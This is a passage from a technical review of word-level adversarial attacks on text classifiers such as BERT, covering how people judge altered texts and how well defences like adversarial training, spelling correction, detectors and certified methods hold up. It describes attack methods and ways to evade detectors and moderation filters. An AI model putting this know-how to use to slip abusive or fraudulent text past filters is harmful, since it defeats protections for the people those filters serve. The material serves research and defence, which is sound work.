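Misspellings did less harm to meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues had at least three crowdworkers label each of 600 news items, half of which HotFlip had altered at the character level. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. TextBugger's developers collected three judgements on each of 500 original and 500 altered texts, a mix of film reviews and toxic comments. Readers classified 95.5% of the originals correctly and recognised the original label in 94.9% of the altered texts. They also marked anything suspicious, and found 30% of TextBugger's changes and 38% of the mistakes already in the texts, so the attack's typos were no more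 conspicuous than ordinary ones.

### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Jin and colleagues also asked human judges whether each altered text was similar to its original. With "similar" counted as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0, the average scores were 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* objects to this question because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

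In the re-evaluation, crowdworkers instead rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each attack and dataset, ten people rated each of 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). In a separate test on MR, people judged whether sentences were real or computer-altered. They flagged 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the originals as altered.

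The researchers then looked for similarity thresholds that matched these judgements. Based on a survey of word pairs, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the embeddings of the old and new words. Keeping that minimum, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and repeated the meaning survey. At 0.98, judges agreed on average that the meaning had survived. That threshold applies to a BERT-based sentence encoder, so it isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's threshold for the Universal Sentence Encoder.

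TF-adjusted is TextFooler's search with these two thresholds and a grammar checker, LanguageTool, that rejects any replacement introducing an error. These are the results against BERT:

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TF-adjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
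| Success, TF-adjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

The word threshold accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the success rate on MR would have been 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence threshold and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

The drop makes valid attacks look rarer than they are. The re-evaluation lists TextFooler's original word threshold as 0.5, but Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7, so the "before" figures may come from a looser attack than the published one. Strict thresholds also reject some acceptable changes. In one review, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while TF-adjusted found the better "clever traits". In another, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which seems harmless, but TF-adjusted found no permitted change that fooled the classifier.

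### A text can lose meaning and keep its label

Changing "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction" makes the phrase strange, but it still sounds more like praise than criticism. People asked whether the meaning is the same will rate it lower, while people asked only to label the sentiment may still call it positive.

The largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), covered both. It surveyed 378 adults about nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers, using texts of up to 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time, without the other version for comparison. The table shows five of the attacks; "particle swarm" is Zang and colleagues' attack, which takes its candidate words from HowNet.

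| Texts | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

55.4% is barely better than guessing between two labels, so the classifier was probably not wrong in a large share of BAE's successes. This is likely because BAE's filters let through words with opposite meanings. TextFooler's texts scored almost as high as the originals, with no statistically significant difference. Jin and colleagues' claim about labels therefore holds for sentiment, even though readers found most of the texts suspicious.

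Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly across a range of up to 40% of words changed, so heavily altered texts were more common in their sample than they would be in a normal attack. This probably inflates the suspicion figures, because suspicion rose with the share of words changed. Label accuracy did not depend on that share, perhaps because one badly chosen word can reverse the meaning of a short review.

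TextFooler does worse when the label depends on exact meaning. *AdvExpander* (2020), which presents a rival attack, had three crowdworkers label each of TextFooler's altered texts. They correctly labelled 84.0% of IMDB reviews but only 71.5% of examples from QQP, a set of question pairs where the task is to decide whether both ask the same thing. One replacement turned a "mechanical engineer" into a "mechanised engineer". *Elephant in the Room* (2020) rated TextFooler the best overall of the attacks it compared for content, fluency and sentiment, though even the best attack can fall short of a fixed standard. On one set of Yelp reviews, TextFooler was the only attack that did not produce poor paraphrases.

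### What the automatic checks miss

Counter-fitting pushes apart word embeddings only for the antonyms on its lists. TextFooler still changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a negative review, and "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals" in a positive one. The swapped words are not dictionary opposites, but each change can reverse the judgement in its sentence.

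Jin and colleagues found that sentence-encoder similarity scores became more stable once texts were longer than about ten words, but most SNLI sentences are not that long. Across their models and datasets, the average share of words changed explained 94% of the variation in average similarity for classification and 97% for entailment. They take this as a sign that both measures work. The result also fits Chiang and Lee's finding that the similarity score is a poor guide to whether the new words were good choices.

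**Perplexity.** A language model's perplexity for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = (1/p_1 · 1/p_2 · … · 1/p_n)^(1/n)

where p_i is the probability it gives token i. Suppose that a correct but rare synonym is 100 times less likely than the original word in a ten-token sentence, and nothing else changes. Perplexity then rises by a factor of 100^(1/10), or about 1.6. Replacing "good" with an equally likely "bad" leaves it unchanged. A limit on perplexity would reject the synonym and admit the antonym.

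The grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of Dyrmishi and colleagues' altered texts, while participants who saw both the original and altered versions reported new errors in 40.6%. This weakens the re-evaluation's advice to prefer automatic grammar checks. Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors, but this result is probably reversed by mistake. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so counting "yes" as an error would reverse the result.

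In one MNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man "thinking in circles of worry", and the second says that he "got lost in loops of worry". Guo and colleagues report that when GBDA changed the second "worry" to "hell", the classifier's label changed from entailment to neutral. Only one word in 14 changed and "loops of hell" is fluent, so a sentence encoder or a perplexity limit probably wouldn't reject the change. A strict word-similarity threshold probably would, but GBDA has none. Whether the classifier made an error is debatable. The second sentence still follows from the first if "hell" is just a vivid word for worry, but a strict reader could say that the first sentence mentions nothing so severe.

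The change from "a living desert camel" to "a living desert animal" is harder to catch, because the words are related and the new sentence reads naturally. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but entailment is not, since every camel is an animal but not every animal is a camel. "You're the Desert Ghost" may rule out being a camel without ruling out being an animal. The model gave its new label, entailment, a score of only 51%. Neutral might be the best label for the altered pair, in which case both the old label and the new one are wrong for it.

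### Attacks written by people

If the algorithms choose words poorly, people might preserve the meaning better. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to mislead a RoBERTa classifier on 170 IMDB reviews by replacing single words while preserving the meaning and grammar. The workers completed three practice tasks first. The interface showed them the classifier's confidence after every attempt and highlighted influential words.

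Other crowdworkers then rated the sentiment of the resulting texts. The values in the last column come from the formula at the start of this section and are approximate, because the researchers left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating.

| Attack | Success | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Queries | Real error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 28% |
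| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 92% |
| Particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 140,956 | 82% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 35% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 33% |

People did worse than every algorithm at keeping the sentiment. They may have resorted to words that changed it when subtler ones failed. Their successful texts that kept the sentiment did not differ significantly in naturalness from the algorithms' texts.

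Mozes and colleagues stress how few queries people needed, but their count leaves out the queries used to produce the highlighting. Scoring every word of an average IMDB review takes about 216 queries, which would bring the human total to roughly 227. That is still fewer than BAE or TextFooler used, but the gap is much smaller. A follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), studies how the workers chose words, using only the texts that kept their sentiment.

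In a long review, the surrounding text can also preserve the label when a substitution reverses one sentence. TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest" in a review that called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". Readers of the whole altered review still rated its sentiment 1.0 out of 5, the most negative score possible, so RoBERTa was wrong to switch its prediction to "positive".

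### GPT-4o as the judge

Human tests are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use a language model instead. To evaluate LBA, the label-only attack that samples its changes, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label altered texts that BERT had misclassified and rate whether they were fully understandable. They compared LBA with four other label-only attacks under their smallest query budgets.

| Dataset | Correct label, original texts | Correct label, LBA | Correct label, other four attacks | Fully understood, LBA |
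|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 66.2% | 60.6–66.1% | 38.0% |
| AG News | 89.4% | 87.4% | 73.2–82.1% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | 92.0–93.0% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% | 61.0–89.3% | 68.0% |

On MR, GPT-4o's label differed from the original for a third of LBA's successful attacks. If GPT-4o's labels are correct, LBA's success rate on MR falls from 90.7% to about 60%. On AG News, most altered items kept their topic even though GPT-4o seldom fully understood them, so a correct label is weak evidence that a text is readable.

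The judge is also a classifier, so altered words can cause it to mislabel text. When LBA attacked a GPT-4o model directly, the model misclassified most MR sentences. Some disagreements in the table may therefore be the judge's errors. If so, the altered text kept its label more often than the table shows.

Ten volunteers also labelled 50 altered texts per attack from MR and IMDB. Their accuracy on LBA's texts was 70.4% on MR and 90.6% on IMDB, close to GPT-4o's figures. This is only a loose check on GPT-4o's labels, because the volunteers' texts were produced with a larger query budget and the paper reports no human accuracy on the original texts.

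One of the paper's examples shows how low the standard for quality can be. LBA changed "top notch" to "top buttocks" and "prompt" to "expeditious" in a restaurant review, and Guo and colleagues present the result as closer to the original and more fluent than the texts rival methods produced. The review is still clearly positive, so Llama 2 was wrong to call it negative, but it doesn't read like normal writing.

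### How good the text has to be

An attacker who only wants a wrong label may not care whether anyone notices the edits. The re-evaluation accepts this and argues that the constraints should depend on the use. For example, someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. People who download a pirated document don't mind that it has been altered, as long as they can still read it.

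Dyrmishi and colleagues set a higher standard for altered text that has to affect human readers. Hate speech that readers no longer recognise as hateful has failed, even if it gets past the filter, and a phishing email in odd English may make its targets suspicious. They also say that the right criteria depend on the threat, and they exempt attacks on systems that involve no people from this standard.

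For an abusive comment, keeping the label matters much more than looking natural, because an insult can still hurt when the misspelling is obvious. The relevant figure is therefore TextBugger's 94.9% for keeping the label, which makes misspellings a more credible threat to moderation filters than most synonym attacks. A fake review, however, has to persuade readers that a customer wrote it. TextFooler usually keeps the sentiment of such a text, but readers suspected that a computer was involved in 61.5% of cases.

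## Defences and how well they hold

A defender can make the classifier less sensitive to replacements, make the influential words harder to find, or look for signs of tampering in the text. How well a defence appears to work depends on the test. Some tests replay texts that an attacker prepared against the undefended model. A fresh attack on the defended model is harder to withstand, and an adaptive attack, designed to get around the defence, is harder still.

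### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data under their original labels. The model then learns from the original text X and the altered text X′ together:

training loss = J(X, Y) + α · J(X′, Y)

Here J is the usual loss, Y is the correct label and α sets the weight of the altered text.

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their character-level news classifier on text altered by HotFlip. To save time, they flipped 20% of the characters at once after a single backward pass. They then ran new attacks on the trained model using beam search, a stronger method.

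| Training | Errors on clean texts | Success of HotFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With changes found by random trial | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real altered texts helped more than training on noise and slightly raised accuracy on clean texts, but more than two thirds of the attacks still worked. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the quick attack used in training and the beam search used in the test. The test covered only flips, not insertions or deletions.

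TextFooler's developers had less success. They collected altered training texts that had fooled BERT, retrained BERT from scratch with them included, and attacked it again. After-attack accuracy rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The attack also had to change more of the words on MR, 21.0% instead of 16.7%. One likely reason for the small gain is that the altered texts targeted the old model's weaknesses, while the retrained model had new ones.

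Attacking the model repeatedly during training would address this, but it requires a fast attack such as A2T ("Attacking to Training"), by Yoo and Qi. A2T ranks words by gradient size to save time, and it checks similarity with a small encoder that needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's encoder. It attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5,988 seconds, about a third of the time TextFooler took.

The model makes one training pass on the clean data and then three more passes. Before each of these three, A2T generates altered versions of 20% of the training texts. For 20,000 IMDB reviews, that means 12,000 altered texts, which would take about 20 hours to generate at A2T's measured speed and 58 hours at TextFooler's.

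Yoo and Qi tested the trained BERT both on old TextFooler texts that had fooled the normal model and against fresh TextFooler attacks:

| Dataset | Old texts that still fooled the A2T-trained model | Fresh attack, normal training | Fresh attack, A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 6.0% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| MR | 42.4% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Yelp | 12.8% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| SNLI | 58.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

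After A2T training, TextFooler still succeeded on two thirds of the IMDB reviews when it could search for new weaknesses, and its success rate on Yelp rose slightly. Against the old IMDB texts, the training looks almost completely effective. It worked best against A2T's own attack, whose success rate on IMDB fell from 42.9% to 12.7%.

TextBugger also reports that adding 2,000 altered texts to the training data cut the share of altered texts that fooled the models from more than 80% to between 11.0% and 28.0%. The paper's description suggests that this test reused existing altered texts instead of generating new ones against the retrained models, so these figures probably overstate the protection.

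The quality of the altered texts used for training matters too. When Yoo and Qi trained BERT on texts with replacements proposed by a masked language model, its accuracy on clean texts fell on all four datasets, including by 2.4 points on SNLI. They suspect that many of these replacements changed the meaning of the texts, which would teach the model wrong labels.

### Correcting the spelling

A spelling corrector can repair a text before the classifier reads it. TextBugger tested this defence by running its altered texts through Microsoft's context-aware spelling checker.

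| Target | Texts | Success before correction | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | IMDB | 100.0% | 20.8% |
| Microsoft | IMDB | 100.0% | 32.2% |
| Google | IMDB | 70.1% | 22.2% |
| Google | MR | 86.9% | 38.2% |
| Google Perspective | Toxic comments | 60.1% | 35.6% |
| Aylien | Toxic comments | 68.4% | 42.7% |

Spelling correction helped a great deal with film reviews but less with toxic comments, where the spellchecker repaired fewer than 40% of the swapped letters. It undid fewer than 10% of TextBugger's whole-word replacements, because a replacement such as "silly" is spelled correctly. Checks that only look words up in a dictionary also miss typos that produce real words, such as "hips" for "ships".

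TextBugger applied spelling correction after the texts had been altered, so the attack could not adapt to it. If a service has a built-in corrector, the attacker's queries also pass through it, and TextBugger would automatically favour changes that survive correction. An attacker could also switch entirely to synonyms. The success rates after correction therefore probably understate what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

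### Restricting what the attacker sees

An operator can also make it harder to find the influential words. Each restriction removes one source of information and leaves other attacks possible:

| Restriction | Attacks it blocks or hinders | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights private | HotFlip, white-box TextBugger, direct GBDA | Score-based, label-only, transfer and blind attacks |
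| Return only the label | TextFooler, PWWS, DeepWordBug, black-box TextBugger | Label-only, transfer and blind attacks |
| Limit the number of queries | Most searches on long texts | Economical label-only attacks on short texts; transfer and blind attacks |
| Add randomness to the output | Rankings based on small score differences | Transfer and blind attacks; searches that average repeated queries |

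Hiding the classifier's scores is a weak defence on its own, since label-only attacks reach very high success rates with enough queries. Limiting queries adds more protection, especially for long texts, but the label-only attack LBA still succeeded on most of the short MR sentences with just 50 queries.

Attackers can also use what they learn from one text to attack the next. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) fits a logistic regression to earlier queries to estimate which words tend to appear in successful attacks, then uses its coefficients to rank the words in new texts. The attacker needs the usual deletion ranking only at the beginning, so a limit on queries per text hinders later attacks less.

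*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) proposes AdvFooler, which randomises the model's internal representation of each text during classification. The same text can therefore get different scores when submitted twice, which confuses an attacker who ranks words by comparing scores. AdvFooler needs no extra training, hardly affects accuracy, and came close to the best existing defences on two datasets.

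Suppose that deleting a word lowers the score by 0.02, while the randomness has a standard deviation of 0.05 (invented numbers). The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a single comparison can't reliably detect the drop. If the noise is independent each time, averaging 100 queries for each version reduces this to 0.007, which is small enough to detect it. Because an attacker can still rank the words by making more queries, randomness is most useful combined with a query limit, though neither measure stops a transfer attack.

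### Detecting altered texts

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* looks for altered texts by hiding words and watching how the model's representation moves. The reasoning is that altered texts tend to lie near a decision boundary, where small changes have large effects. The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the text through the target model and average the output vectors of its tokens. This gives a single vector e(X) for the text.
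2. Rank the words by the size of the gradient.
3. Mask each of the top 20 words separately and measure how far the vector moves: s_k = 1 − cos(e(X), e(X with word k masked)).
4. Pass these movements and the importance scores, in word order, to a small LSTM trained to recognise altered texts.

On average, masking a word moved the vector by 0.028 in altered texts and 0.014 in unaltered ones. The ratio between the two was almost as large when the masked words were random (1.88, compared with 1.93 for the gradient ranking). The instability therefore seems to affect the whole text, not just the words the attacker changed.

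Choosing words by gradient still improved detection. On AG News items that TextFooler had altered to fool RoBERTa, the detector was 88.7% accurate with the gradient ranking and 77.5% accurate with random words. The gradient ranking also placed the changed words higher than two attention-based rankings did. In Yelp reviews with up to six changed words, its top 20 words included more than 80% of the changed ones, whereas 20 random words from an average 152-word review would include about 13%.

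Across six combinations of dataset and model, detection accuracy ranged from 85.9% to 91.9% for TextFooler and from 89.5% to 96.8% for DeepWordBug. For BERT-Attack it ranged from 75.5% to 87.0%, and only one of the six results reached the paper's headline figure of 85%. A detector also needs suitable training examples. When GPS was trained only on DeepWordBug's misspellings, its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on BERT-Attack's texts.

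RTD-Guard, by Zhu and colleagues, uses part of ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot replaced tokens. During ELECTRA's training, one network fills gaps in a text with plausible words, and a second network predicts whether each token is original. Finding an attacker's synonyms is similar enough to this second task that RTD-Guard can use the second network unchanged. RTD-Guard needs neither altered training texts nor access to the target's weights.

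It masks the five tokens that ELECTRA finds most suspicious and queries the target model with the text before and after masking. The detection score is

S = (F_c(X) − F_c(X masked))²

where c is the label that the target gave the text before masking. With the default threshold of 0.09, RTD-Guard reports an attack when the confidence score changes by more than 0.3.

In a news item about an email scam, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". The target model's prediction switched from Science and Technology to World, with a score of 0.54. After masking, the prediction returned to Science and Technology with a score of 0.96, so World scored at most 0.04. The detection score is therefore at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

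Zhu and colleagues tested four word-replacement attacks on three datasets. The table gives the share of altered texts that RTD-Guard caught when it was set to raise false alarms on 10% of normal texts. TF-adjusted is the stricter version of TextFooler that uses a grammar checker.

| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
| IMDB | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
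| Yelp | 99.1% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 100% |

A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for a busy service. If 100 of 10,000 texts are altered, RTD-Guard would catch about 98 of them and also flag 990 normal texts, so about one warning in eleven would be correct. An operator could use the warnings to choose texts for a further check, but they would be too unreliable for rejecting texts automatically.

The two detectors' papers disagree about using gradients to rank words. Zhu and colleagues argue that gradients pick out words that matter naturally as well as words the attacker changed. Masking five important words in a normal review can remove its opinion and cause a false alarm. The words that look most out of place are often names, so masking them is less likely to do this. In the GPS paper's tests, gradients were the best of four ranking methods, but ELECTRA's was not among them. GPS also learns the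 pattern of movements in normal texts, which may make it less vulnerable to this problem.

Neither paper tested an attacker who knew about the detector. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could discard every replacement it flags without querying the target. This would leave fewer candidates, but it is not known how many attacks would still succeed. The results for TF-adjusted show that better grammar and closer synonyms are not enough to escape RTD-Guard, but that attack was not designed to fool ELECTRA.

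Zhu and colleagues also left out misspellings, reasoning that spelling checkers often filter them easily. TextBugger's results after spelling correction suggest that this assumption is optimistic.

### Proving that the label cannot change

Certified defences offer a proof instead of a test result. Each word w has a fixed list of permitted synonyms, S(w). A certificate for a text X guarantees that

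F(X′) = F(X) for every X′ in which each word is either the original or one of its listed synonyms

With eight synonyms per word, a 20-word sentence has 9^20, or about 10^19, possible versions. No one can test them all, so a proof of robustness has to cover them together. The proof also holds against an adaptive attacker who uses only the listed synonyms.

The interval bound method encloses the embeddings of a word and its synonyms in a box, then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest scores any point in the box could produce. If the correct label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, no permitted replacement can change the prediction.

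The box also contains points that belong to no word, which makes the bounds wider than necessary. Suppose a word and its two synonyms have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.3) and (1.1, −0.1), and the score is the sum of the two numbers. The real scores are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, but the box covers 0.8 to 1.1 in the first number and −0.1 to 0.3 in the second, so the bounds on the score are 0.7 and 1.4. If the rival label scores 0.8, all three words are safe, but the method cannot certify the text because the lower bound is below 0.8.

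**Random masking.** Another method classifies many copies of the text, each with only k randomly chosen words visible, and takes a majority vote. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, describe this as the random subspace method. If an attacker changes T of the text's d words, copies that show none of them vote as before. The share of copies whose votes can change is

Δ = 1 − C(d − T, k) / C(d, k)

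where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. In the worst case, all these votes move from the leading label to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the lead is greater than 2Δ. For a 100-word text with ten visible words and three changed ones, Δ is 0.27. A vote of 80% to 20% is therefore safe, because the lead of 0.60 exceeds 0.55. With a fourth changed word, the required lead rises to 0.70 and the guarantee is lost.

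This certificate needs no synonym list. It covers any replacement of up to three words, including misspellings, but not insertions that change the number of words. It takes a lot of computation, since the vote can require more than 1,000 runs of the classifier. A classifier given only a tenth of the words will also miss some of the meaning.

Wang and Jia reuse the same votes to find the words behind a prediction. They score each word by how often the copies that show it produce votes for the predicted label, which adds about 0.03 seconds. They also prove a guarantee against attackers who try to keep their changes out of the explanation. An operator could use the explanation to investigate an attack that has got past the certificate.

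**Limiting slope and curvature.** Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train a network to respond smoothly to changes in its input. They calculate M_j, the steepest possible slope of an output with respect to input number j, and T_jk, the largest possible second derivative with respect to inputs j and k. If a replacement changes the inputs by δ, the output changes by at most

Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|

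Training penalizes large values of the sums M and T. M limits the slope, and T limits how quickly it can change.

The theory is weaker than the paper suggests. M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum alone is a valid bound, and adding the second can only loosen it. A curvature term would tighten the bound if the first sum used the actual slope at the original text, which is often much smaller than the maximum slope. Penalising curvature may still make the trained network more robust, but this would have to be tested by experiment.

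The paper's main result is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo questions with a convolutional network, 23.4 points more than the same approach with only the slope penalty. Bouri and colleagues measured this by running the particle swarm attack on 1,000 questions that the network had classified correctly, so the figure is not the share of texts with a certificate, and a stronger attack could lower it. The attack also takes its replacements from HowNet rather than from the paper's own set of permitted synonyms, which are up to eight neighbours in GloVe embeddings.

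The network's accuracy on unaltered questions also fell from 72.6% to 63.3%. If 90.7% of its correct answers stay correct under the attack, the network is right on about 57% of all questions. The slope-only method scored 67.3% under the same attack. No rival method scores higher under attack than on clean texts, which suggests that the rivals' scores are percentages of all questions, including those the model got wrong before the attack. If so, the new method did worse than the slope-only one.

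A certificate based on a synonym list covers only substitutions from that list, so an attacker can still use a misspelling, insert a word or take a synonym from another dictionary. The list can also be wrong. A list built from GloVe could pair "expensive" with "inexpensive", and a classifier certified for that swap would have to give a restaurant review the same label whichever word it contained.
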